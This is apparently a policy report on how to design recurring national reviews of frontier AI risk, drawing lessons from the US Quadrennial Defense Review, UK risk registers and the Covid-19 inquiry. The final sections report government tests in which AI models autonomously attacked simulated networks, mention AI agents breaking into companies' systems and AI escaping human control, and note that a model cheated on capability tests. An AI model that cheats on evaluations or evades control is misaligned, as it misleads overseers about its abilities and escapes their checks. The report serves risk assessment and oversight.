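The rule prevented a department from picking a low forecast to save money or a high one to justify a programme it already wanted. It also allowed for new science without another act of Congress. The law let the Secretary choose which studies to use on how climate change would affect societies, economies and US security, provided they were "appropriate and available". Congress also instructed him to apply the subsection without harming national security, which gave a reluctant department some room to argue.

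A mid-range figure has a drawback when damage grows faster than its cause. Suppose scientists consider 1, 2 and 3 degrees of warming equally likely, and damage rises with the square of the warming. The middle projection gives a damage score of 2² = 4. The average over all three is

(1² + 2² + 3²) / 3 = 14 / 3 ≈ 4.7

Planners who used only the middle projection would therefore underestimate the damage by about 14 per cent. They would also have no plan for the worst of the three cases, in which the score is 9. The legal rule removed the department's bias, but it had planners consider one possible future instead of a range.

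The clause brought climate change into the review. The Congressional Research Service found an extensive discussion of the subject in the 2010 report, apparently written to meet the requirement. The Pentagon placed it in a chapter on reforming its business practices, although the Research Service noted that the implications of climate change went well beyond those practices. It is harder to establish whether the clause changed any plan for bases or forces.

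### How well the Pentagon complied

The Pentagon delivered its reports broadly on time, but the Congressional Research Service describes its record on the detailed list of items as mixed. After the 2001 review, GAO's *Quadrennial Defense Review* (2002) recommended that the Secretary make someone clearly responsible for each legal requirement and give Congress more complete information about the analysis of forces. The Pentagon had done neither by the time it released the 2006 review, so GAO closed both recommendations as not implemented.

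The most precise test came in 2010, when Congress required GAO to check the new report against all 17 items within 90 days. GAO's *Quadrennial Defense Review* (2010) counted an item as addressed only if the public report or a classified supplement explicitly covered every part of it. By that standard, the Pentagon addressed 6 items, partly addressed 7 and did not directly address 4: the role of the reserves, the ratio of combat to support troops, the movement of resources between theatres of war, and possible changes to the military's command plan. Officials said that circumstances had changed, that some of the analysis was too large to summarise, and that they would report on certain items separately.

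The assumptions were among the partly addressed items. The table shows GAO's findings on the five subjects the law listed at the time.

| Assumption | What the Pentagon reported in 2010 |
|---|---|
| Readiness of US forces | No readiness levels; analysts used the rate at which units rotated overseas as a substitute, but the report gave these rates incompletely |
| Cooperation of allies | A general discussion, without the types of forces that allies might provide |
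| Warning times | Examples in the classified supplement, but not the warning times for every scenario |
| Smaller operations | A wide range of such activities in the scenarios, under different names |
| Intensity, length and outcome of conflicts | A general discussion of the phases of operations, with no assumptions about how conflicts would end |

GAO also read the classified supplement, so secrecy alone does not explain these gaps. The scenarios included details of what allies would do, so analysts had made those assumptions and the Pentagon had left them out of the report. Members of Congress could find out whether the force depended on a month's warning or a week's for some scenarios but not for others.

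The law required the Secretary to send Congress a further report, within 30 days of the audit, on every item that GAO rated "not directly addressed". GAO gave the assumptions its middle rating, so the Secretary did not have to supply the missing figures. A department could avoid a further report by writing a few general sentences on each item.

GAO also said that it had checked only what the report covered, and had not evaluated the Pentagon's methods or validated its results. Even a perfect score of 17 would not have shown Congress whether the warning times were realistic.

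### What the outside panels criticised

The 2010 panel, co-chaired by former national security adviser Stephen Hadley and former Secretary of Defense William Perry, unanimously reached a harsher verdict. It thought the Bottom-up Review had been useful because officials felt free to question existing plans. In its view, once the law required such reviews, they became part of the bureaucratic routine and justified decisions the Pentagon had already made.

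The Quadrennial Defense Review Independent Panel compared the forces that each review recommended. Three of the first four reviews endorsed the existing force structure, and the other, in 2006, neither specified nor changed it. Over the same period, the Pentagon moved away from planning for two large regional wars, and the threats it described became much more varied. The panel concluded that either the existing forces would suit every possible future or the process could not produce an alternative.

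A more charitable explanation is that military equipment takes so long to build that forces could hardly change much between reviews, even if the reviewers had wanted them to. The panel noted that the F-22 fighter took more than 14 years to go from the choice of a manufacturer to the first operational squadron. The Congressional Research Service also reports the view that changes in forces may eventually catch up with changes in strategy. But slow procurement does not explain why the 2010 review failed to describe the forces of 2030. The law required a 20-year programme, but the Pentagon based its analysis on scenarios only five to seven years ahead. The panel considered the focus on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan understandable, but said the result was not the long-term plan the statute called for.

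The panel also believed that the budget had shaped the review far more than the review would shape later budgets. It warned of a coming "train wreck" in personnel, equipment and the size of the force, and recommended a larger Navy.

In 2014 the next panel, the National Defense Panel, with Perry again as a co-chair, reported that nobody had heeded this warning. It found that uncertainty over budget levels had dominated the new review, although the law required recommendations independent of the budget. The panel put only part of the blame on the Pentagon. It accepted that officials had described the choices they would face under the caps that the Budget Control Act of 2011 had set on defence spending. A 20-year plan that ignored those caps would have complied better with the law but been of little use to an official preparing the next year's budget.

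The panel also compared its conclusions with those of the Chairman, who this time did report bad news. It found that both his assessment and the review repeatedly warned that risk would grow, even if Congress approved the modest increases the President had requested. The panel itself judged that the armed forces would soon be at "high risk" of failing to carry out the strategy. It admitted, however, that any calculation of this risk was subjective and that more money might not reduce it. Both panels wanted larger forces, but neither had a measure that could prove to a sceptical legislator how much safer those forces would make the country.

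### Did any finding change budgets or forces?

The reviews led to some decisions. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2006), the 1993, 1997 and 2001 reviews projected the size of each service in some detail, and the Air Force received authority for the equivalent of 20 fighter wings. The 2006 review emphasised special operations forces and produced about 170 initiatives, which the Pentagon tracked in a database. In 2010 officials told GAO that the proposed budget for fiscal 2011 concentrated on the review's priorities. The Congressional Research Service reports that participants valued the process more than the report because the process made senior leaders examine strategy and spending together.

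The evidence for larger effects is weak. The Congressional Research Service cites a frequent criticism that significant changes in defence policy were difficult to trace to the results of any review. Air & Space Forces Magazine found the 2006 report hazy about the future size of the force, which was one of the review's main questions. The review concluded that the number of military personnel was about right, but GAO found that the reviewers had taken existing numbers as given and studied only the mix of skills. Within a year, long before the next review, the Secretary of Defense announced plans to add 92,000 soldiers and marines.

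Other big changes happened outside the four-year cycle. In January 2012 the Pentagon issued new strategic guidance that gave priority to Asia and the Pacific and moved away from large stabilisation missions. In 2013 it examined what it could afford under three different budgets. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2014 review drew on both exercises. By the time of that review, leaders had already made many of the decisions it was supposed to inform.

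The panels had no clearer effect on spending. A year after the 2010 panel asked for more investment, Congress passed the Budget Control Act. The 2014 National Defense Panel calculated that the act and its automatic cuts had removed a trillion dollars over ten years from Defense Secretary Robert Gates's fiscal 2012 plan. It found that Congress had restored only $43 billion. Congress had eased the caps in December 2013, seven months before the panel reported, so the report cannot have caused that change. The fleet did not grow either. The panel gives 289 ships for 2006 and 284 for 2015, although the Navy may have changed how it counts them.

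The reviews may have had influence that this evidence doesn't show, because nobody can observe what the Pentagon would have done without them, and preventing a bad decision leaves little trace. Still, after five editions, a supporter of the QDR could point to many initiatives and much useful discussion, but to very few cases in which a finding changed the size of the force or the budget against the wishes of the people in charge of them.

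### Why Congress replaced the review

Several bodies had suggested changes to the law years before Congress acted. In 2007 GAO proposed that Congress remove required items that other reports already covered or that the Pentagon's new planning methods had made obsolete. Some of the analysts it interviewed wanted the Pentagon to focus on broad strategic questions and explain the basis for its key assumptions. Congress instead kept adding requirements. By 2014 the Congressional Research Service was reporting complaints about a "barnacle-like accretion" of old ones.

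Critics also objected that a review was due every four years even if little had changed, and that four years could be too long to wait after a major change. The Congressional Research Service pointed to the rules for the National Military Strategy as a possible model. Every two years, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to submit either a new strategy or, if he thought one unnecessary, a simpler update. Some observers doubted that anyone could say much of value about defence 20 years ahead.

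The 2010 panel had gone furthest, recommending that the QDR end and that the President and Congress jointly establish a standing panel of senior outside experts. This panel would assess the country's strategic situation at the start of each presidential term, before the departments wrote their plans. It could also start an off-cycle assessment on its own initiative if a major event cast doubt on the last one.

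Congress did not adopt that design. It turned the QDR into a "Defense Strategy Review" in the defence act for fiscal 2015, then replaced that review with the National Defense Strategy in the act for fiscal 2017. Long-standing complaints that the reports were overloaded and defended existing plans probably explain most of the change.

Some of the QDR's structure survived. The Secretary must still produce a strategy every four years and set out the threats, planning scenarios and allied contributions it assumes. Congress also created a separate Commission on the National Defense Strategy, with members chosen by congressional leaders, to do much of what the National Defense Panel had done. The greatest loss was in public information. The QDR was a public report with a classified supplement, whereas the National Defense Strategy is classified, with an unclassified summary. Officials may write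 more frankly in secret, but outside experts can no longer check most of the assumptions.

### What would carry over to AI?

Congress could copy the list of assumptions into a law on AI, with stricter wording. The 2010 report shows that "assumptions relating to warning times" is too loose, because a few examples can pass as a partial answer. The law could require a number, a date and a reason for each assumption. For example, the government might have to state how many months it expects between a dangerous capability first appearing in a leading laboratory and the release of an open-weight model that has it. An auditor could then check each entry, and the government would have 30 days to supply anything missing.

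The rule that the Secretary must print the Chairman's assessment in full would be just as easy to copy and would cost almost nothing. The panel's rights to regular briefings and direct access to information would also be worth keeping, provided the panel had enough staff to use them. The record suggests that a small panel should concentrate on testing the government's assumptions and leave a complete alternative plan to a body with more time and money. The climate clause shows how to choose an assumption when the government has an interest in the answer, but this method requires an outside body whose projections most experts accept. How AI planning assumptions could be written depends partly on whether AI has a comparable body.

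Other features of the QDR depended on its subject being defence. Analysts could count ships, brigades and aircraft, yet the Pentagon still had no satisfactory measure of risk five years after it introduced its risk framework. A review of AI would have fewer natural units to count. Defence equipment also lasts for decades. The Air Force chose the F-16 in 1975 and was still receiving improved versions in 2005, so an estimate of the number of fighters remained useful for years. An inventory of frontier models would be out of date within months.

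The most important difference is that the Pentagon commands the forces it reviews. The Secretary can order a unit to report its readiness, and can move troops or ask Congress for new equipment if a review finds a weakness. Private companies build most frontier AI, and they hold the test results, the training plans and the models themselves. A government reviewer would have to rely on what companies chose to share unless the law required them to disclose this information, as Senator Hawley's bill would by making them hand over code and model weights. After the review, the government could strengthen its own networks and hospitals, but it would need regulation, contracts or the companies' agreement to change the models.

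The officials who wrote the QDR were judging programmes that they or their colleagues had planned, which gave them a reason to find those programmes adequate. A department that neither builds frontier AI nor depends on it would have less reason to reach a favourable conclusion. This advantage would shrink if the department also promoted the AI industry or bought its products, as the Pentagon now does.

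## What do the UK's national risk reviews show?

In the UK's main risk review, the National Security Risk Assessment, the department responsible for a danger also assesses it. The US Quadrennial Defense Review had a similar weakness, because the Pentagon judged its own programmes. Officials revise the UK assessment several times a year, although no statute requires them to. Pandemic planning before 2020 relied on a single scenario, and a public inquiry later examined why nobody had corrected this. The Climate Change Act 2008 comes closest to the three-part design. It requires a climate risk assessment every five years, with independent advice, and ministers must respond with a programme.

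### How officials score the risks

The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the UK over the next two to five years. Its public version, the National Risk Register, first appeared in 2008. The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026. No act of Parliament obliges central government to produce either document. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires local bodies, such as councils and emergency services, to assess risks, and they publish registers for their own areas.

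The law sets no interval between editions, so the gaps have varied from one to three years. The classified assessment changes more often. In its response to the Covid-19 inquiry, the UK Government (2025) said that officials now update risk assessments several times a year, as new evidence arrives or the danger changes.

Each risk has a "lead government department", such as the health department for pandemics. That department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes as the worst plausible version of a risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. No formula separates the plausible from the highly unlikely, so departments have to use judgement. Official guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence encouraged them to work on the scenario with experts, such as chief scientific advisers,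 the intelligence community, industry and outside academics. Cabinet Office officials could challenge the department's draft.

The department then scores the scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. The likelihood score refers to the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only the next two for malicious risks such as cyber attacks, because those can change much faster. The same score can therefore mean different things. If the chance is equal in every year, the yearly chance p follows from the chance P over n years:

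p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

The table applies this formula to the official bands.

| Likelihood score | Chance over the whole period | Yearly chance, accidents and natural hazards (n = 5) | Yearly chance, malicious risks (n = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 0.04% | Under 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1.0–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
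| 5 | Over 25% | Over 5.6% | Over 13.4% |

A flood and a cyber attack could both be in the middle of band 4, yet the attack would be more than twice as likely in any one year. A minister dividing next year's money between them could easily miss this.

The impact score combines seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, international order and the environment. An earlier edition of the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* described scoring each kind from 0 to 5 according to its scope, scale and duration. A single score lets planners rank a heatwave against a terrorist attack, but risks with the same score may need completely different preparations.

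Outside experts also review the scores. In 2025 the government promised eight standing groups of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair and the freedom to set its own agenda. This is stronger than the consultation that the older guidance encouraged. However, the department still owns the assessment, and the government describes the groups' role as challenge and advice. That description does not give them a right to publish a separate estimate if the department rejects their advice.

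Officials do revise their assessments. For the 2026 edition, they raised the impact score for a water supply failure to 5, "catastrophic", because further analysis pointed to much more serious effects on essential services than they had expected. They also updated the assessment with lessons from the power cuts that spread across Spain and Portugal in 2025. A new entry, "digital resilience failure", followed a global IT outage in July 2024. Two of these three changes followed real failures, which suggests that the process adapts well to events that have already happened. Frontier AI is a harder test of this process because some of its worst outcomes have no precedent.

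### What the 2026 edition says about AI

The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* announced seven new risks. The government's documents name eight, perhaps because one revises an older risk: cyber attacks on water infrastructure, data infrastructure and police systems; interference in the democratic process; disruption to data infrastructure; disruption to the criminal justice system; accidental damage to the gas network; and digital resilience. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* pointed out that some of the new cyber scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties. Officials removed the threat of disruption to Russian gas supplies because the UK now relies less on Russian gas. The register now contains 87 risks and eight linked scenarios.

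AI appears in the register mainly as something that makes other risks worse. The guide gives the example of cyber attacks, which AI can automate, speed up and put within reach of less skilled people. The UK government also treats the "evolving impact" of AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually weakens the economy, security or way of life. It assesses 26 such risks separately in its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025). Whenever departments update the main assessment, they must give evidence of how chronic risks affect the sudden emergencies they are responsible for. The department responsible for the risk of power cuts, for instance, has to consider whether AI makes them more likely or more severe.

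This is a sensible way to deal with misuse, and a national review of AI could use it too. The departments that understand water or electricity would then have to think about AI themselves instead of leaving it to a technology ministry.

It works less well for a loss of control over AI. The guide doesn't mention autonomous AI or a loss of control, and none of the eight named additions is such a scenario. In its July progress report on resilience, the UK Government (2026) discusses AI as a risk to the economy, jobs and social trust, and warns about deepfakes. The classified assessment may cover more, since according to the guide, the government leaves some highly sensitive subjects out of the public version.

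An existing plan would still be of some use because the UK prepares for consequences that many emergencies share. A hospital that has lost its network needs the same paper records and backup power whether a criminal or an uncontrolled AI system caused the failure. But if an AI system caused it, police would have no attacker to arrest or deter, and officials might have to find every running copy of the model and persuade a foreign company to shut it down. Nobody is likely to rehearse those steps unless a planning scenario requires them.

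The scoring rules would also need changing. It is hard to call an AI system's escape from control malicious if no human wanted it, so officials might assess the risk over five years, as they do for floods. But they assess cyber attacks over two years because those change quickly, and that reason applies at least as strongly to frontier AI.

Ministers have since taken up the subject outside the register. On 12 October 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems, the government announced that it would prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the plan included no timetable, new regulatory powers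 or obligations on developers.

The register has been slow to cover AI before. AI first appeared in the 2023 edition, and Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that the document "barely mentioned" it. Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed in 2023 UK National Risk* (2023) reported that he wanted a sub-committee of the National Security Council to track the risk. As a minister in 2026, he gave Parliament the annual resilience statement that accompanied that year's edition.

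### How pandemic planning came to rest on influenza

Before 2020, the UK's worst-case pandemic scenario was an influenza outbreak. Influenza was a reasonable starting point because it had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, but officials made the mistake of treating the most likely cause as almost the only one. They listed other new infectious diseases separately and assumed that these would cause much smaller outbreaks, so neither entry covered a coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza.

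The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, published its Module 1 report, on preparedness, in July 2024. The inquiry concluded that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable because two other coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had already caused deadly outbreaks abroad. It called leaving such a pandemic out of the risk assessments "a fundamental error" by the health department and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that ran the assessments (quoted in City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry*).

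The choice of scenario affected how the UK prepared. NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 Public Inquiry Module 1 report* (2024) lists five flaws that the inquiry found, including reliance on the influenza scenario and a focus on coping with the disease instead of stopping its spread. These two flaws are connected, because planners who expect a virus to spread too fast to contain will prepare hospitals and mortuaries but have little reason to build a system for tracing millions of contacts. When a different virus arrived, the country had to create that system during the emergency.

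The most likely scenario can be a poor basis for a whole plan. Suppose, for illustration, that the next pandemic has a 60 per cent chance of being influenza, a 25 per cent chance of being a coronavirus and a 15 per cent chance of being something else. A plan that works only for influenza would fail in 40 per cent of cases. A slightly weaker plan that works for both influenza and coronaviruses would fail in only 15 per cent.

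Several safeguards should have exposed the error. A 2016 exercise called Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS and raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing, but the government did not settle them in time. The inquiry criticised a wider failure to learn from exercises. It also found that scientific advisers had too little freedom to express different views, and that ministers heard too narrow a range of opinion and did not question it enough. Baroness Hallett called this "groupthink". The health department's pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and no law set a deadline for reviewing it.

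Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that the inquiry noted a widespread belief, in Britain and abroad, that the UK was among the best-prepared countries. By the end of 2023, more than 235,000 people in the UK had died with Covid-19. The inquiry thought better preparation might have avoided some of the human harm and financial cost, but it could not say how much.

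### What the inquiry recommended and what the government did

The inquiry made ten recommendations. The table covers the ones relevant to designing a recurring review. Its second column comes from the government's January 2025 response, and its third comes mainly from the July 2026 progress report.

| Recommendation | First response | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess a range of scenarios, not one worst case | Agreed, but kept the worst case as the benchmark for general preparations | Method under review, with changes from 2027 |
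| Write a UK-wide strategy and reassess it at least every three years | Rejected a single UK-wide document; promised a resilience strategy | Action plan published in July 2025, progress report a year later |
| Hold a pandemic exercise at least every three years | Planned one for 2025 | Exercise held; full report expected in winter 2026 |
| Report to Parliament at least every three years | Kept its existing annual statement | Statement given in July 2026 |
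| Bring in "red teams" from outside government to attack plans and advice | Agreed they were useful; promised to strengthen central capability | A dedicated team tested the national assessment of 23 response capabilities |
| Create an independent statutory body | Made no commitment to create one | Cabinet Office piloted independent panels in December 2025 |

The government accepted the inquiry's advice on how often to report more readily than its advice on what the reports should contain. An annual statement is more frequent than the three-yearly reports the inquiry had asked for, and in June 2025 the UK Government (2025) marked that recommendation as closed. But the inquiry had also wanted each report to weigh the cost of accepting a risk against the cost of reducing it, and to list the recommendations ministers had rejected. The January response promised neither. A minister can therefore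 give a general statement every summer without having to explain why the government left a known weakness alone.

The inquiry also wanted reports on exercises published within three months, but the government replied that this could take up to 12 months for a large national exercise. Exercise PEGASUS, the biggest pandemic exercise in the country's history, informed a new pandemic strategy in March 2026, well before its public report was expected. Outsiders therefore could not yet check whether the strategy dealt with everything that had gone wrong in the exercise.

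The government reasonably argues that a demanding worst case gives planners a figure for sizing stockpiles and emergency teams. It also says its guidance already requires departments to consider several scenarios when they assess a risk. The 2026 register now plans for an unknown disease, "disease X". It still assumes that half the population falls ill, as the old influenza planning did, but departments now consider five routes of transmission. The UK Health Security Agency has gone further by using several sets of planning assumptions in its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), the first edition of which was published in June 2026.

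The statutory body caused the sharpest disagreement. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report* statement, Baroness Hallett called it her most important recommendation. The body would have advised the UK's four governments, assessed how prepared they were and recommended what capacity they needed. Markson (2025), in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, reported that the government avoided committing to the proposal. The government agreed that independent advice was essential but said it needed more time to find the right way to obtain it.

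Baroness Hallett wrote in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025) that preparations had failed largely because no single, permanent body existed to give such advice. She also complained of "opaque language that conceals a lack of concrete action".

The government can reply that ministers have to remain responsible for policy and spending, and that a new body might add to the confusion over who does what, since the inquiry wanted fewer organisations with overlapping responsibilities. The Cabinet Office's promised panels could do much of the new body's work, because they will draw on experts from outside government and recommend improvements. But the Cabinet Office decides when to convene them, and a future minister could let them lapse. A permanent statutory body could examine a risk even if ministers preferred not to.

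The inquiry also wanted to abolish the lead-department system for the largest emergencies, because it had found that one department could not easily coordinate the rest. The government kept the system and gave the Cabinet Office a larger role. An AI emergency would test this compromise, because the technology department might understand the model while other departments dealt with hospitals, banks and power stations.

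The Cabinet Office says that about £1 billion in health protection measures supports the new strategy, and that a network of biosecurity centres will receive £1.83 billion. Ministers might have spent much of this after Covid-19 even without an inquiry, so not all of it can be attributed to the inquiry's recommendations.

### The five-year duty under the Climate Change Act

The Climate Change Act 2008 made a similar exercise a legal requirement. Section 56 requires the government, at least every five years, to lay before Parliament an assessment of the risks climate change poses to the UK. Ministers may delay, but they must publish their reasons and a new date.

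Before each report, ministers must take into account the advice of the Climate Change Committee, an independent body that the same act created. The committee has to deliver this advice at least six months before the report is due and publish it. Ministers can disagree with the committee, but they cannot change its findings or keep them secret.

Section 58 requires the government to follow the report with a programme that addresses the risks. The programme must contain objectives, policies for meeting them, and timescales, and ministers must present it as soon as reasonably practicable. The committee then assesses progress every two years, and the government must respond to the points the committee raises. None of the American reviews has as complete a sequence of warning, response and inspection.

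The timetable has worked fairly well. Governments delivered their risk assessments in January 2012, January 2017 and January 2022, and followed each with a programme about 18 months later. In the latest completed round, the committee gave its advice on 61 risks and opportunities in June 2021 and identified eight areas that needed attention within two years. The government presented its own report seven months later and the programme in July 2023, 25 months after the advice, when the two years had passed. The fourth report is due by January 2027.

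The committee has judged the results to be poor. In March 2023 it examined 45 outcomes that a country well adapted to climate change would need, and found fully credible plans for only five. It did not find enough evidence that the country was reducing its exposure and vulnerability fast enough for any of the 45. A year later it judged that the new programme fell far short of what the country needed. In April 2025, after a change of government, it did not rate delivery as "good" for any outcome.

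Flood defences and cooler hospitals take years to build, so a programme from 2023 could hardly have produced many results by 2025. The committee also has high standards, and a rating below "good" doesn't mean that nothing has happened. But the plans were also weak, and this was the third programme under the act.

The law gives ministers wide discretion over what they promise in a programme. In October 2024 the High Court rejected a challenge by Friends of the Earth and two individuals, who had argued that the objectives in the 2023 programme were too vague. A government can therefore comply with section 58 even if its independent adviser considers the plan inadequate.

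The same act also sets a binding target for greenhouse gas emissions in 2050 and requires governments to set a legal limit, called a carbon budget, for each five-year period on the way. The same committee advises on these budgets and reports on progress. UK emissions have roughly halved since 1990, and governments met the first three budgets. The comparison with the adaptation part of the act is imperfect, because emissions were already falling before 2008, and cheaper renewable power and the decline of heavy industry also helped. Still, only the emissions part gives the committee a number against which to judge ministers.

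The committee has tried to supply such numbers for adaptation. In October 2025 it advised the government to prepare for at least 2 degrees of global warming by 2050. Engineers could use this independent planning assumption to decide how high to build a flood wall or how much cooling to put in a school. But unlike the QDR law's clause on climate projections, the 2008 act does not require departments to plan with the committee's figure.

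### Which features led to action?

The table compares the three systems on the features a law on AI would have to settle.

| | NSRA and National Risk Register | Pandemic planning before 2020 | Climate risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty on central government | None | None to review the scenario | Yes |
| Interval | Rolling updates; public editions every one to three years | None fixed; strategy dated from 2011 | Five years, with progress reports every two |
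| Outside scrutiny | Expert panels that advise the department | Advisers with limited freedom to dissent | Statutory committee that publishes its own findings |
| Duty to respond | None | None | Programme, then replies to progress reports |
| Result | Regular changes to entries and scores | Preparations mainly for influenza | Reports and programmes, but weak delivery |

The planning assumption had the most direct effect on what officials did. Before 2020 they prepared for influenza and neglected contact tracing because their worst-case scenario was an influenza pandemic.

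Independent scrutiny helped expose problems. The Climate Change Committee has repeatedly told Parliament that plans were inadequate, whereas no comparable body warned Parliament about the influenza scenario. Such a body might have made the same mistake, since foreign experts also admired Britain's preparations. It would at least have needed members who did not depend on the health department and had a duty to consider diseases other than influenza.

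Scrutiny alone did not get anything built. Ministers received the committee's criticism in 2023, 2024 and 2025 and could answer it with more plans. The duty to respond guaranteed only a written response, and even that may not require a statute. Baroness Hallett had no legal power to make the government respond to her recommendations within six months, but it responded two days before her deadline. A statutory duty matters more when public attention has moved on, as it usually has by the third or fourth edition of a review.

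The fixed five-year interval made successive governments return to climate risk, while no one required them to revisit the pandemic strategy. But the register's rolling updates let officials add a risk or raise a score without waiting five years. The two methods could be combined, with a full review on a date set by law and a duty to revise individual entries between reviews.

Action was most likely when someone was accountable for a measurable task, as with carbon budgets. For AI, a law could require the government to respond to each finding by naming a responsible official and setting a budget, a deadline and a test of success. For example, if a review found that water utilities took 30 days to fix a serious software flaw, the government might promise to cut this to five days by a given date. The independent assessor could then measure repair times instead of judging whether a programme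 sounded credible.

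## What would a review of frontier AI examine, and on what evidence?

A reviewer would have to examine five linked questions: what models can do, who can use them, what those people could attack, how well the defences hold, and what the state could do in an emergency. Each question needs its own evidence, even when all five concern a single incident, such as a criminal group using a model to break into a regional water company and demand a ransom.

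| Link | Question about the water company | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What models can do | Could a model get from an office computer to the systems that run the pumps? | Capability evaluations (tests of what a model can do) |
| Who can use them | Could this group obtain such a model and get past its safeguards? | Threat intelligence, tests of safeguards |
| What they could attack | Can an outsider reach the company's systems? | Network scans, software checks, incident reports |
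| How well defences hold | Would staff notice the intruder and shut him out in time? | Exercises, incident reports |
| What the state could do | Could officials contain the attack and keep people supplied with water? | Exercises, expert judgement |

The formula in the first section put most of these links into a single success rate. A reviewer could separate them:

expected serious incidents = N × a × c × e × d × r

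As before, N is the number of hostile groups (here only those that can use a capable model), and a is the number of attempts each group makes per year. The other four letters are the shares of attempts that meet each remaining condition: the model has the skill (c), the attacker can reach the target (e), the defences fail (d), and emergency measures fail to prevent serious harm (r). With invented figures of 10 groups, 20 attempts each, and shares of 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5, the expected number of serious incidents in a country is 3 a year.

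The uncertainty matters more than the estimate of 3. If each share could be half or double its estimate, the answer could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 48. Perfect tests of the model would settle c but only narrow the range to about 0.4 to 24. A government that spent its whole research budget on testing models would therefore still be very uncertain about the risk to its water supply. The links also affect each other, since a model that is better at finding weaknesses will usually be better at getting past defences too.

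### Testing what models can do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests advanced models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model starts with access to the network and must find a route through it without guidance.

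In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

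The May results were stronger. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. In April, Mythos Preview had not got past the office network that leads to the control system. For the water company, Cooling Tower is the more worrying result because it resembles the route from an office computer to the pumps.

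Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. By a standard statistical method, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent, and 6 in 10 with a rate from 26 to 88 per cent. A review should report the counts as well as the percentages.

These ranges were also easier to attack than many real networks. They had no staff watching for intruders and few of the usual defensive tools, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to. This kind of simulation does not show whether a model could break into the water company's network from outside, or whether the company's night shift would notice.

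AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route to the target. On 1 December 2026 it announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, a cost that a criminal group could easily afford.

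The harder range still differed from a real company in important ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human or AI security team responded to alerts. One Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defence, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But the NCSC's deputy technology chief noted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the simulated network may also have been more secure than many live ones. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that real networks are always harder to attack than the test range.

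### When models outgrow the tests

Testers often summarise a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model can complete it at a stated success rate. AISI estimated, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. This measure still depends partly on expert judgement, because AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

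The method stops working when a model can do nearly everything in the test. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. By May 2026 Mythos Preview was completing all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited the amount of text the model could process. Without that limit, AISI could not calculate a time horizon. Models that pass every long task would get the same score whether they could manage 15-hour tasks or 150-hour ones.

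Models that cheat on tests also make their abilities harder to measure. In June 2026 METR, an American non-profit that measures time horizons for software work, estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours of human work, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model had cheated. METR had already warned that its tasks could not give reliable estimates above 16 hours.

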